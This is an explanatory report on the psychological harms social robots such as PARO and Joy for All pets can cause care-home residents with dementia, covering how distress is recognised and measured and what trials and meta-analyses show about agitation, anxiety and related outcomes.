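# Psychological Risks of Social Robots in Care Homes: Discomfort, Stress and the Feeling of Being Watched

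## Social robots in care homes and the harms they can cause

A socially assistive robot, or social robot, helps people mainly through social interaction, such as comfort, conversation or encouragement. Care homes (here, nursing homes and other residences with round-the-clock care) use these robots to soothe residents, give them something to hold or talk about, lead games and exercises, or connect them with relatives. Trainum, Tunis and colleagues (2023), in *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities*, found 69 studies of robots in care facilities, published from 2002 onwards. Sixty of them concerned robots for company or social interaction, and residents and staff mostly reported good experiences. But some residents respond with distress, meaning fear, anxiety, agitation, shame or anger.

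### The robots a resident may meet

Robot pets are social robots shaped like animals. Researchers have studied PARO, a fur-covered baby seal from Japan, more than any other. When someone pets it, PARO moves its tail and opens and closes its eyes. It also makes seal-like sounds and can learn to respond to its name (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012, *Granny and the robots*). It has sensors for touch, light, sound, temperature and posture (Hung, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health*). Joy for All pets are simpler and react to touch and movement. The cat meows and rolls over, the dog barks and the bird chirps. The cat or dog costs 250 to 300 Australian dollars, compared with about 8,000 for PARO (Koh, Carroll and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia*).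 JustoCat, a Swedish robot cat made for dementia care, has washable fur and purrs and "breathes". Sony's AIBO is a robot dog with a hard, metallic-looking body. It walks, chases a ball, signals moods through its tail and eyes, and senses distance, sound, vibration and pressure.

Lovot, made by the Japanese company Groove X, has a soft, rounded body on wheels and does not resemble any particular animal. It follows people around and approaches them for hugs. It uses cameras and microphones to recognise faces and react to voices, and it also responds to touch.

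Humanoid robots have a head, torso and arms, and speak and gesture. NAO is just under 60 centimetres tall and walks on two legs. Pepper is about the height of a young child, rolls on a wheeled base and carries a tablet on its chest. Both have cameras, microphones and touch sensors. In care homes, Pepper mostly runs bingo, memory games and exercise sessions, so *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that "entertainment robot" might describe it better.

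A telepresence robot is a screen and camera on wheels that lets a remote user see, speak and often steer. Giraff, one such model, links residents with relatives or care providers. The resident talks to another person, who can look around the room and may be able to drive the robot through it.

Figures on how many care homes use social robots are hard to find. Fukuoka Prefecture's *介護ロボット・ＩＣＴの導入状況に関するアンケート調査結果*, a survey of care providers in southern Japan in late 2025, found 18.6% using care robots, another 8.9% using them in part, and 58.2% using none. These figures are weak evidence about social robots in particular, because they include machines that lift people or help them bathe, and only about one provider in six replied. Recent evidence from elsewhere shows pilots and small purchases. Most of the 31 nursing assistants interviewed for *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care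 Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* (2026) had no hands-on experience with a care robot. The Queensland home that Koh and colleagues studied had up to 60 residents and bought five Joy for All pets. One of its recreation officers remembered an earlier seal robot that had ended up in a cupboard.

### Why residents meet a robot differently

Most care-home residents are very old, and many are frail. Koh and colleagues report that at least half of residents in Australian homes have dementia. In the Canadian Lovot study that Hung and colleagues describe, the 36 residents had an average age of about 87. 61% used a wheelchair, 27% used a walker, and only 8% moved about independently.

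Dementia makes it harder to understand what a robot is. For *Robotic misinformation in dementia care* (2024), Persson, Thunman and colleagues spent about 100 hours in five Swedish dementia care homes that used inexpensive robot cats and dogs. One resident, shown a robot cat without explanation, asked whether it was alive and then whether it would pee indoors. She came to enjoy it, but another person may stay confused, and an explanation helps only as long as the person remembers it. In *Using a Robot to Address the Well-Being, Social Isolation, and Loneliness*, a study of a video-call robot in care homes, staff saw that residents with dementia were delighted to see their relatives' faces, but still advised assessing a person's cognitive and physical abilities before using it.

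Residents with poor hearing or sight miss cues that a designer may have counted on. One resident in the Queensland home could not hear the robot pets meow or bark, and a resident who misses these sounds may get no warning before the robot moves. Residents with weak arms may also be unable to push a robot away. A 90-year-old there said that reaching out to pat the robot hurt her shoulder, and a staff member found the pets too heavy for some residents to hold.

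Residents also depend on staff, who usually decide who gets the robot, when it appears and when it leaves. After one Canadian project ended, Hung and colleagues returned to collect a PARO, a robotic seal, and found that staff had placed it with residents without supervision. No safety problem had arisen, but a resident who disliked the seal would have had to find someone to take it away. Residents can't avoid a robot as easily as a visitor can walk out of a shop, because the lounge is their living room. Their bedroom may be the only other place to go, and a robot that moves by itself may be able to follow them.

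### What can go wrong

Fear is the easiest harm to recognise, though staff can still misread it. In one of the Swedish homes, a care worker moved a robot cat closer to a resident named Paul, who said it could "scare the crap out of anyone". The two care workers laughed, but Paul did not, and they took the cat off the table. Because he said it should have been a dog, Persson and colleagues concluded that cats frightened him and that it mattered little that this one was a robot.

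Stress can also build up slowly when the robot works as intended. Care workers told the same researchers about a woman who grew anxious whenever the robot cat meowed, because she thought it was hungry or in pain. After they switched off the sound, she stroked it contentedly. Similarly, in two of the studies that Trainum and colleagues reviewed, older people believed that the robot depended on them and felt a responsibility they did not want. Distress may also show as agitation (restless, repetitive or aggressive behaviour), which is common in dementia with or without a robot.

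Humiliation often takes the form of infantilisation, which means treating adults like children or making them feel treated that way. At breakfast in another of the Swedish encounters, a care worker said in front of a resident, Eva, that the robot cat did not work on her at all. Eva said that she had never used it and that it was "too childish". A researcher believed he had seen her playing with it the day before. She may have forgotten or been embarrassed, but either way, being offered the cat now insulted her. Another resident, Dora, was hurt in a different way. Her care worker had told her at the start that the cat was a robot, but Dora later came to think that its stiff ears needed a vet, and the care worker played along. When Dora worked out the truth, she was upset and asked, "But why are you tricking me?"

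Relatives can find the use of a robot undignified even when the resident does not. In one of the Canadian projects, a son found his mother's PARO session embarrassing, although she was enjoying it. In the Lovot project, however, two residents themselves said that the robots were for people needier than they were.

Social robots can also make residents feel less in control, which is a less visible harm. Some residents in Sweden tried to hush a barking robot dog, as they would a real one, but it kept barking. Persson and colleagues suggest that this can leave a person feeling powerless, though the residents did not say so themselves. They also cite earlier work in which staff pressed residents to interact with a robot, sometimes by physically guiding them, and residents responded with annoyance and anger. In a study set in private homes, some people with dementia said that operating a telepresence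 robot overwhelmed them.

The feeling of being watched depends on what a resident notices or believes. Sharkey and Sharkey imagine a remote operator steering a robot around someone's apartment before they are dressed or while they are in the bath. They also describe a real 106-bed retirement home in Osaka where robot teddy bears timed how quickly residents answered questions and reported the results to staff. A resident who knew this might well have felt examined. One who did not know, or had forgotten, would lose privacy without feeling any discomfort, so discomfort is a poor guide to what a robot records.

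### The ethical debate

Most of these worries were already part of the ethical debate when *Granny and the robots* appeared. Sharkey and Sharkey start from welfare: if robots harm older people's wellbeing, that is a clear reason to object to them, however much work they save. They then consider robots that assist, robots that monitor and robots that keep people company, and arrive at six concerns:

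- less human contact;
- a stronger sense of being an object, with less control over one's life;
- loss of privacy;
- loss of personal liberty;
- deception and infantilisation;
- the question of when older people should control robots themselves.

Not all of this applies equally to a robot seal, because their discussion of objectification mainly concerns machines that lift, feed or move people without consulting them.

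Sharkey and Sharkey think the danger lies in how people use robots, and they propose rules rather than rejecting robots. Under these rules, a robot should ask permission before it moves anyone or begins monitoring, and it should show when it is monitoring. They disagree with the philosopher Robert Sparrow about deception. He argued in 2002 that a robot pet benefits its owner only if the owner is deluded about what it is, but they reply that a person may knowingly play along. On infantilisation, they cite research in which older people treated robots as a grown-up activity.

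The Swedish observations partly support both sides. Several residents enjoyed a robot they seemed to know was artificial, as Sharkey and Sharkey would expect. But Dora was told at the start what the robot was and still felt tricked, so telling a resident once does not always prevent this kind of hurt.

Leineweber and colleagues later reviewed 248 publications and sorted the arguments into hazards, opportunities and unsettled questions, with at least 60 broad themes. The hazards for residents include some that the 2012 paper hardly discusses: jealousy when others share the robot, distress when someone takes it away, self-blame when a person cannot make it work, and shame at what needing a robot might signal to others. They also stress that the same function can be welcome in one setting and intrusive in another. They consider it unsettled whether some deception is acceptable for the sake of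 comfort.

The review catalogues harms, and a long entry does not mean that the harm is common. It does not grade the quality of the publications, and it describes much of the discussion as "speculative hope and fear". For example, it illustrates "feeling uncomfortable" with a quotation from a paper on the opinions of vocational care students, and humiliation with dialogue from a feature film. For negative emotional reactions, however, it quotes a review of actual PARO sessions, some of which provoked anger, wandering, fearfulness and agitation.

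### Three kinds of evidence

Claims about harm draw on stated fears, observed distress and measured outcomes, and writers often run them together.

People's stated fears about robots can help identify which harms to look out for, but they can't show how often those harms occur, and the people who express them are often not residents. The nursing assistants in *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* anticipated barriers to using robots, but most of them drew on news, social media or robots they had seen in public places. *Care Monitoring and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) discusses older people's and carers' views of a robot as a monitor, but in private homes.

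Observed distress, reported by someone who was there when a resident met a robot, is much stronger evidence that a given harm can happen, but some accounts are less direct than others. The researchers saw Paul's fear and Eva's indignation themselves, but they heard about the worried woman from her care workers and about Dora from a colleague of the care worker involved. The five homes were also chosen because they already used robot animals, so the sample may leave out homes that had tried them and given up. The cause of distress can also be unclear, since a person with dementia may become agitated during a session for reasons unrelated to the robot.

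Measured outcomes come from studies that score residents on a scale, ideally with a comparison group that had no robot. Few of these studies are strong. Only 7 of the 69 that Trainum and colleagues found were randomised trials, and about two-thirds of those that reported their size had 25 participants or fewer. In one PARO trial with 43 residents, summarised in *The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care*, agitation, anxiety and depression did not differ significantly between the groups. This could happen if the robot had no effect, or if it calmed several residents and badly upset one. Studies may also miss humiliation entirely, because the questionnaires they use most often cover depression, mood and loneliness, and none includes a question about whether the robot made the person feel like a child.

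## Recognising and measuring distress in residents

Paul could say that the robot cat frightened him, but many residents can no longer put their feelings into words, and others have forgotten the session by the time anyone asks. Staff have to judge these residents' distress from their behaviour. Researchers mostly use rating scales, many of which track dementia symptoms over weeks and were not designed for studying robots.

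### Signs of distress and their other causes

A carer sitting with a resident and a robot can look for:

- turning away, closing the eyes or trying to leave;
- pushing the robot off, hitting it or throwing it;
- screaming, crying or calling for help;
- a frightened face, trembling, or a start when the robot moves;
- going still or silent after talking or moving freely.

*Psychological Well-Being in Cognitively Impaired Persons*, a form on which carers rate a resident's previous 24 hours, lists several signs of distress, including a frightened expression, pulling away from contact, and repeatedly asking to go elsewhere. Stillness is the easiest sign to overlook, because a quiet resident makes no demands and can look content.

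All these signs have other possible causes. PrescQIPP's *Pain assessment in advanced dementia (PAINAD) scale* treats clenched fists, pushing away and striking out as signs of pain. Interacting with a robot may even cause the pain, as it did for the Queensland resident whose shoulder hurt when she reached out to pat one. A loud television, hunger, a full bladder or an infection can also make someone restless. A new sedative can make a resident withdraw, and some antipsychotic drugs cause a restlessness that looks like anxiety. In *Validation of the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory Observational (CMAI-O) Tool* (2019), Griffiths, Albertyn and colleagues cite research showing more agitation in the evening and during washing or toileting, so a resident may already be agitated when a session starts straight after a bath.

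Timing is the best clue to the cause of a resident's distress. If a resident flinches each time the robot moves its head and settles when someone takes it away, the robot is the likely cause. This is not proof, because the carer who removes the robot also brings attention and a kind voice, which can calm a resident who is in pain. Staff can test for this by checking for pain before the session and observing the same resident at the same hour on another day, with the carer but without the robot. They should remove the robot before investigating, because a resident who pushes it away is also refusing it.

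### Scales that look back over days or weeks

The Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory (CMAI) remains one of the most widely used agitation scales in dementia research, according to *Effects of a complex intervention on agitation and aggression*, a study that used its 14-item short form. The full version has 29 items, including hitting, pushing, throwing things, pacing and screaming. As Cohen-Mansfield (1991) explains in the *Instruction Manual for the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory (CMAI)*, a nurse or other caregiver rates how often each behaviour occurred over the past two weeks, from 1 (never) to 7 (several times an hour). Weeping is counted under "making strange noises", but there are no separate items for a frightened face, turning away or falling silent.

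Raters record how often a behaviour happens but not how severe it is, so one brief scream and five minutes of screaming can get the same score. Cohen-Mansfield also tells raters not to judge whether a behaviour has an explanation. If a resident shoves a robot away because it scares her, the nurse scores a push, and nothing on the form connects it with the robot. Later versions add a rating of how disruptive each behaviour is, but that rating mostly reflects the trouble the behaviour causes other people.

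The published agreement between raters, around 0.9, is less reassuring than it looks because Cohen-Mansfield counted two ratings as agreeing if they were within one point of each other. Two raters could therefore count as agreeing even if one recorded "never" and the other recorded a single episode in two weeks.

The Brief Agitation Rating Scale (BARS) keeps ten of the 29 behaviours so that nurses can complete it quickly. Medical Algorithms' *Brief Agitation Rating Scale* lists the items, which include pushing and screaming but not throwing things or trying to get to a different place. Nurses again score each item from 1 to 7 according to how often the behaviour occurred over two weeks. The scale separates low frequencies more finely than high ones, but a behaviour that occurs twice in that time fits both "2 or 3 times in 2 weeks" (3 points) and "once a week" (4 points).

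*Rating Anxiety In Dementia* (RAID), by Shankar, Walker and colleagues (1999), comes closer to measuring fear. A rater scores 18 symptoms from 0 (absent) to 3 (severe), again over two weeks, and a total of 11 or more suggests clinically significant anxiety. One item covers being frightened and anxious, and another an exaggerated startle at noise. An item on worry linked to false beliefs would suit the Swedish resident who thought the robot cat was hungry. But phobias and panic attacks, the headings that best describe terror of a robot animal, are only described in writing and don't count towards the total, so someone who reads only the score will miss them.

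Nurses can complete RAID using observation, medical records and a short interview with the resident, as was done in 17 Norwegian nursing homes for *Trajectories of quality of life and their association with anxiety* (Goyal, Bergh and colleagues, 2018). The study used a cut-off of 12 for the Norwegian version. Anxiety scores were closely correlated with depression scores (0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so a high RAID score may partly reflect low mood.

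The QUALID scale, which Goyal and colleagues also used, measures quality of life in late-stage dementia. An interviewer asks a caregiver about 11 behaviours over the past week, and totals run from 11 (best) to 55 (worst). Weiner, Martin-Cook and colleagues (2000), in *The quality of life in late-stage dementia (QUALID) scale*, also have raters note how well they know the resident, which is useful when the caregiver's only contact with the resident is handing out medicines. Some items separate reactions to outside events from moods with no apparent cause. If the robot made a resident look sad once that week, the score for sadness would rise by one point.

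Long rating periods make sense for assessing whether someone's condition has changed. The International Psychogeriatric Association's definition of agitation, summarised in *A Confirmatory and an Exploratory Factor Analysis of the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory*, requires at least two weeks of behaviour severe enough to impair relationships, social functioning and daily activities. A resident who is terrified for five minutes would not meet that definition. Longer periods can also reveal harm that a session record would miss, such as a resident lying awake worrying about a robot pet.

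Staff can shorten the period covered by the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory (CMAI). In *The outcomes of a person-centered, non-pharmacological intervention in reducing agitation*, a study in rural Australian nursing homes, raters completed the CMAI up to three times a day, once per shift, for five days before and after the intervention. The *Pittsburgh Agitation Scale* (Rosen and colleagues, 1994) also suits short episodes. The rater circles the highest intensity seen during the rating period, so one loud scream is recorded even if the resident is calm for the rest of the shift.

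### Watching emotion during the session

Observers can rate a resident's emotions from what they see, without relying on anyone's memory of the past two weeks. In *Observed affect in nursing home residents with Alzheimer's disease*, Lawton and colleagues (1996) developed a method for rating pleasure, interest, contentment, sadness, anxiety and anger from a resident's face, movements and other cues. They tried it with 253 residents who had dementia and 43 who did not. Researchers now often use a related five-emotion version, the Observed Emotion Rating Scale. In *The usability and feasibility validation of the social robot MINI*, a study protocol for people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment, observers rate each emotion over ten minutes from 1 (never) to 5 (more than five minutes). *An Immersive Virtual Reality Room to Enhance Positive Affect and Engagement*, a nursing-home study,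 gives the scores in between as 2 for under 16 seconds, 3 for 16 to 59 seconds and 4 for one to five minutes.

These scores measure how long an emotion lasts, not how strong it is, so ten seconds of terror and ten seconds of mild unease both score 2. Raters also depend heavily on the face, which Parkinson's disease and advanced dementia can make less expressive. There is no separate item for humiliation. *Older Adults' Engagement and Mood During Robot-Assisted Group Activities in Nursing Homes* describes an attempt to rate a longer list of moods, including "ashamed" and "scared", but raters could not reliably observe guilt. They also rated the mood of the group as a whole, so the rating could miss a frightened person among cheerful neighbours.

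Video lets researchers time distress more precisely. In *Connecting the person with dementia and family*, a study of a telepresence robot, coders checked every five seconds of each call for pleasure, anger, fear and sadness, so five minutes of continuous fear would produce 60 entries. The researchers then divided each call into five equal parts and averaged the entries for each part across all residents' calls. This averaging can hide one very bad call even when the coders recorded the distress.

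### When a session record and a two-week scale disagree

Ruth, an invented resident, becomes restless once a day and repeats the same question once a day. Over the next two weeks, she has four ten-minute sessions with a robot seal. She enjoys the first three. In the fourth, she strokes the seal for three minutes until it lifts its head and cries out. She screams, shoves it off her lap and weeps, and she looks frightened for just over five minutes. Over the same two weeks, her restlessness and repeated questions drop to once a week each, perhaps because she has more company.

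| Record | Two weeks before | Two weeks with the robot |
|---|---:|---:|
| CMAI total (29 to 203) | 37 | 36 |
| BARS total (10 to 70) | 20 | 19 |
| Observed fear, worst session (1 to 5) | No session | 5 |

Ruth's CMAI total improved by one point in the two weeks when she was terrified. Restlessness and repeated questions each fell from 5 to 3, taking off four points, while screaming, pushing and weeping each rose from 1 to 2, adding three. Her total stayed below 45 throughout, and *Healthcare resource utilisation and costs of agitation in people with dementia* gives a total above 45 as the usual sign of clinically significant agitation.

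Cohen-Mansfield advises against adding up all 29 items, but the manual's criteria would not help in Ruth's case. Before the robot came, her daily restlessness and questions each met the criteria for agitated behaviour. Afterwards, she met none of them, because one push and one scream were too infrequent. If the nurse filling in the form was off duty during the last session and nobody told them what happened, the total would be only 33.

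RAID would do little better. Even if the nurse gave Ruth the maximum of 3 for both fear and startle, those items would add only 6 points towards the cut-off of 11.

Averaging the scores in the session record can also mislead. Ruth's fear scores were 1, 1, 1 and 5, which average 2, the score for less than 16 seconds of fear. It is safer to report the worst session and the number of sessions with any fear, and to note briefly what the robot did just before the distress, how long the distress lasted and what ended it.

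The two records contain different information. Ruth may well have been calmer overall, and the robot seal may have contributed, but neither would justify putting the same seal back on her lap.

### Asking the resident

Researchers who study how people respond to robots have their own questionnaires. The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, which Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues developed in Japan, measures how far people agree with 14 statements, some about imagined situations such as robots having emotions. The same group's Robot Anxiety Scale has 11 items on worries such as how a robot will move or whether it will understand what people say. The Godspeed questionnaires, by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, include three "perceived safety" items, on which people rate their own feelings from anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised.

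A resident with mild dementia may manage some of these questionnaires if someone reads them aloud. In moderate dementia, imagined situations and five-point answers become much harder, and in severe dementia the person may just choose the last option they heard. The Negative Attitudes scale measures opinions about robots in general, but someone who dislikes the idea of robots may still enjoy a particular robot cat. The Godspeed items are short and concern the present moment, but they include the uncommon word "quiescent", and feeling surprised doesn't necessarily indicate distress because surprise can be pleasant. If a care worker answers for a resident, the result may reflect the care worker's own view of robots.

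Asking residents is still worthwhile. Goyal and colleagues cite evidence that people with mild to moderate dementia can reliably describe their own quality of life, though this becomes difficult in severe dementia. The MINI protocol includes a simpler question that staff could adapt: "Is there anything you don't like about MINI?" It is best to ask while the robot is still in view, and to have someone other than the session leader ask, because many people are too polite to criticise an activity to the person who ran it.

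### Skin conductance, heart rate and cortisol

Physical measures mainly show arousal, meaning how activated the body is, although they seem to avoid the problem of language. Skin conductance sensors pass a tiny current between two points on the skin, usually on the fingers or wrist. Sweat makes the skin conduct better, and the reading begins to rise one to three seconds after something startling or exciting, which is fast enough to match a reaction to one of the robot's movements. Heat and physical effort also raise the reading, while dry skin and some medicines lower it.

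Heart rate responds within seconds, but one set of nerves speeds it up and another slows it down. It may drop briefly when a resident attends to something new, and rise when they are frightened, laughing or lifting a heavy robot. Beta-blockers and pacemakers, both common in older people, can reduce these changes.

Cortisol, a hormone that the adrenal glands release under stress, usually peaks in saliva about 20 to 30 minutes after a stressful event begins, so a sample taken as the robot leaves may be too early. Levels are highest soon after waking and fall during the day. Steroid medicines and ordinary events can also affect the result. In *The Effects of Hand Massage on Stress and Agitation*, a hospital pilot study of people with dementia, researchers sometimes took saliva from the comparison group during physiotherapy or medical appointments, which can themselves be stressful.

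None of these measures can separate pleasure from fear. Skin conductance and heart rate may jump by the same amount whether a resident is delighted or terrified when the robot seal moves. Measuring another hormone does not solve this. In *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels*, people rated themselves happier while interacting with the robot, but their levels of oxytocin, a hormone often associated with bonding, fell. The researchers knew about the happiness only because these participants could report it.

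Sensors work best alongside video, because the sensor marks when something happened and the video helps show whether the resident was delighted or afraid. But residents have to tolerate wearing the sensor. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* that people with dementia were reluctant to wear the armbands used to measure sleep and movement, especially at night. If the most anxious residents take the sensor off, the remaining data will make the group look calmer than it was.

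### Who does the rating

A person who has argued for buying a robot, or has just spent half an hour coaxing a resident to hold it, may mistake a grimace for a smile. A care worker who resents the extra work may make the opposite mistake. Griffiths and colleagues point out that a resident who becomes fitter through an exercise programme and walks more may get a higher agitation score because staff see the walking as "wandering". *Relationship between the severity of agitation and quality of life*, a German nursing-home study, notes that the burden on carers may have biased their ratings of both agitation and quality of life.

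Robot trials are hard to blind because residents and staff can see who has the robot. Of the trials that Fan and colleagues assessed, only one had a low risk of bias from people knowing who was in which group. Some of the trials also did not use blinded assessors.

Griffiths and colleagues compared staff ratings of agitation with those of outside observers in a trial in 50 English care homes. The observers, who did not know which homes had received the intervention, watched residents for five hours on one day and scored the same 29 behaviours as the CMAI. Their scores correlated only weakly to moderately with the staff's: 0.44 at the start, 0.23 after six months and 0.28 after 16 months. Observers generally recorded less agitation. Staff may have exaggerated it, but the observers also missed evenings and personal care because they watched only shared areas during the day. The two methods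 are therefore not interchangeable, though it is unclear which was more accurate.

Blinded video coding removes part of the bias. Someone with no stake in the robot watches clips in random order, without knowing the session number or what the researchers hope to find. Hiding the robot is harder. In one comparison described in *Understanding Engagement in Dementia Through Behavior*, coders scored residents' faces as positive, neutral or negative every ten seconds while the residents interacted with PARO or a stuffed lion. A coder who sees the whole frame can tell which one the resident has. Researchers can crop the video to the face and mute the sound for the coders scoring expressions, then ask different coders to use the full video to score pushing, reaching and turning away.

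At least two people should code some of the same clips separately before discussing them. Griffiths and colleagues required their observers to reach 80% agreement with another researcher before they began. In *Assessing the Impact of an Original Soft Communicative Robot*, a Japanese nursing-home study, two care professionals and an outside researcher coded three-minute videos and settled their differences through pilot recordings and discussion. Including an outsider helps, though discussion can pull that person towards the insiders' view.

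Outside coders, however, don't know the resident. A daughter or long-standing care worker may recognise a nervous laugh that a coder would score as pleasure. She can watch the same clip without seeing anyone else's scores. If she disagrees with the coder, the team should review that moment before counting it as enjoyment.

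## Estimating how often residents react badly

No randomised trial gives a reliable estimate of how many residents in a hundred a care home robot will upset. These trials randomly assign residents or whole homes to a robot group or a comparison group, then compare the groups' average scores, which can hide the few residents who got worse. Most existing counts of bad reactions come from staff recollections or lists of who dropped out.

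### What the trials show on average

Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, gathered 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants and pooled the results of 20 in a meta-analysis. Only 14 of the 34 trials involved older adults with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Nine involved autistic children, four children in hospital, and seven other adults, such as people recovering from a stroke.

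Because the trials used different scales, Kim and Jeon divided each difference between groups by the spread of the scores. The result is Hedges' g, where about 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a moderate one. Positive numbers favour the robot. The last column gives their rating of how certain the evidence is, from very low to high.

| Outcome | Trials | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | 95% prediction interval | Certainty |
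|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84) | −0.42 to 1.30 | Low |
| Agitation | 4 | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71) | −0.26 to 0.89 | Very low |
| Depression | 7 | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49) | −0.36 to 0.76 | Very low |
| Quality of life | 5 | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71) | −0.86 to 1.16 | Very low |
| Stress and pain | 6 | 0.53 (−0.48 to 1.53) | −1.57 to 2.62 | Very low |
| Social-communicative skills | 5 | 0.45 (−0.52 to 1.42) | −1.66 to 2.56 | Very low |
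| Cognitive function | 4 | 0.18 (−0.62 to 0.98) | −1.11 to 1.47 | Very low |

The confidence interval is the plausible range for the average effect across all settings. The prediction interval is the range in which the true average effect in a new setting, such as one more care home, should fall. It is wider because it also allows for real differences between settings:

pooled effect ± t × √(variance between settings + standard error²)

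For agitation, Kim and Jeon estimate the variance between settings at 0.018, and their confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.12. With only four trials, the t multiplier is 3.18. The prediction interval is therefore 0.32 ± 3.18 × √(0.018 + 0.015), or about −0.26 to 0.90, which matches the published one apart from rounding.

All seven prediction intervals include zero, so a home can't assume that a robot will make its residents better off on average, and it might make them worse off. Even an interval entirely above zero would not rule out harm to individuals, because it describes the average effect in a new home, not how much reactions vary among its residents.

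Only the result for neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as delusions, anxiety and apathy, was statistically significant. When Kim and Jeon recalculated it six times, leaving out a different trial each time, it lost significance in five. Three of the trials in this pool had used agitation or anxiety scales, and Kim and Jeon also counted those scales in the agitation pool. The top two rows of the table therefore overlap heavily and should not count as separate signs of benefit. None of the 34 trials had a low overall risk of bias.

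Only two of the six trials in the "Stress and pain" row concern older adults, although it sounds like the most relevant row for a report on distress. One of the two, by Pollak and colleagues, tested a robot pet with people living in the community. The other four trials involved children, including some having a needle inserted or visiting an emergency department. Trials of robots that distract children from a needle provide very little evidence about whether a robot seal will frighten a care home resident with dementia.

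Kim and Jeon also credit two results to two trials each. They attribute an agitation difference of −1.89 points both to a trial of a humanoid robot in Hong Kong and to an Australian PARO trial, whose own paper reports it. They attribute another agitation result, 5.5 points on the Brief Agitation Rating Scale, to both a Norwegian and a Spanish trial. Abbott, Orr and colleagues (2019), in *How do “robopets” impact the health and well-being of residents*, list that scale only for the Norwegian trial, so the result is probably from that trial. It is unclear whether these mistakes affected the pooled estimates, but the original papers are a safer source for the results of individual trials.

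### Why a 2025 analysis looked more favourable

In March 2025, Fan and colleagues concluded that robots reduce both agitation and anxiety in people with dementia. Their estimate for agitation was −0.36 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.17), where a minus sign means less agitation. This effect is almost the same size as Kim and Jeon's 0.32. The two analyses differ mainly in how much uncertainty they allowed for.

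Fan and colleagues used a fixed-effect model for agitation, which assumes that all the trials estimate one true effect. They chose it because a statistical test found no sign of variation between the trials, but such a test can easily miss variation when there are only four. Kim and Jeon assumed that effects vary between settings and used a correction that widens the confidence interval when trials are few. With the usual multiplier of 1.96 instead of 3.18, their interval for agitation would have been about 0.08 to 0.56, which excludes zero. Their more cautious method is easier to defend here because the trials differed in their robots, sessions and participants.

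The two pooled analyses of agitation also had only two trials in common, the Australian and Norwegian PARO trials. One of the other trials in the 2025 analysis involved people with dementia living in the community. Fan and colleagues found signs that trials with unfavourable agitation results may have gone unpublished, although correcting for this statistically barely changed the estimate.

Kim and Jeon's later analysis did not pool anxiety separately, so it did not overturn the earlier result for anxiety. The 2025 result comes from two trials with 102 people in total, and the average reduction was 1.93 points on a scale from 0 to 54. One was a pilot trial of PARO for people with dementia and chronic pain. The other was an American trial by Petersen and colleagues whose anxiety results are hard to interpret.

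For neuropsychiatric symptoms, Kim and Jeon found a benefit, while Fan and colleagues found no clear benefit (−0.09, from −0.35 to 0.16). This is probably because Kim and Jeon added agitation and anxiety scores to that category. With so few trials, moving a single trial to another category can change which outcome appears to improve.

### The main care-home trials

The largest trial tested whether PARO, a robot seal, does more than a soft toy. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, enrolled 415 residents with dementia in 28 homes in Queensland. Of these, 138 received PARO, 140 received the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and 137 had their usual care. Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant handed over the seal, left the resident alone with it for 15 minutes and then collected it.

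After ten weeks, residents given PARO were slightly less agitated on video than those given usual care (an effect size of 0.12, where 0.2 is considered small). PARO was no better than the switched-off seal at reducing agitation, though residents looked at and spoke to PARO more. Care staff's ratings on the short Cohen-Mansfield inventory showed no clear difference between PARO and usual care (−1.89 points, with a confidence interval from −5.81 to 2.02).

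In the videos, residents also showed more anger with PARO than with usual care in week 1 (an effect of 0.20) and week 5 (0.26). In week 5 they also showed more anger with PARO than with the switched-off seal, which suggests that the movement or sound may have been responsible. By week 10 the differences were no longer statistically clear, and fear did not differ clearly at any point. These were secondary results among dozens of comparisons, so some could be due to chance.

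Jøranson and colleagues' Norwegian trial used PARO in group sessions. According to Abbott and colleagues, it enrolled 60 nursing-home residents with dementia, and staff led half-hour sessions twice a week for 12 weeks. The comparison group received usual care. The trial is often cited as showing that PARO reduces agitation and depression. But residents in the PARO group also spent time with staff and one another. The trial had no comparison group that met for a different activity, so the benefit could have come from the company.

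Petersen and colleagues' trial included 61 people with dementia in the United States, 35 of whom used PARO. Those 35 met in groups for 20 minutes, three times a week for 12 weeks, while the others continued with activities such as music and exercise. Abbott and colleagues could not tell whether participants lived in assisted or independent housing, so the trial may not represent care homes well.

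Petersen and colleagues reported that anxiety fell more with PARO than in the comparison group. But Abbott and colleagues point out that the comparison group had less anxiety to begin with, and that the analysis did not account for this. People who start with high scores have more room to improve. They also tend to score closer to average the next time, because some of them were having a bad fortnight when first assessed. Both effects would make PARO look more effective than it was.

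It is unclear whether anxiety rose or fell in the trial. Kim and Jeon found that the trial's table calculates change as the later score minus the earlier one and reports increases of 2.5 points with PARO and 0.55 without it, which would mean that anxiety rose more with PARO. The paper's conclusion describes a decrease, so Kim and Jeon treated the numbers as the size of the improvement. They are probably right, but the contradiction matters because this trial provides much of the 2025 evidence on anxiety.

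The most favourable results come from Cornwall, in south-west England. In *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues (2022) gave each of four homes a Joy for All robot cat and dog, and compared them over four months with four homes that continued as usual. Staff decided when and with whom to use the pets. Of the 83 residents who took part, 63 survived to the four-month assessment. Staff rated residents' neuropsychiatric symptoms on a scale that the researchers scored from 0 to 120. The average score fell by 9.6 points in the homes with robot pets and rose by 2.8 in the others. Anxiety also improved more in the homes with pets, but agitation did not differ significantly between the two groups.

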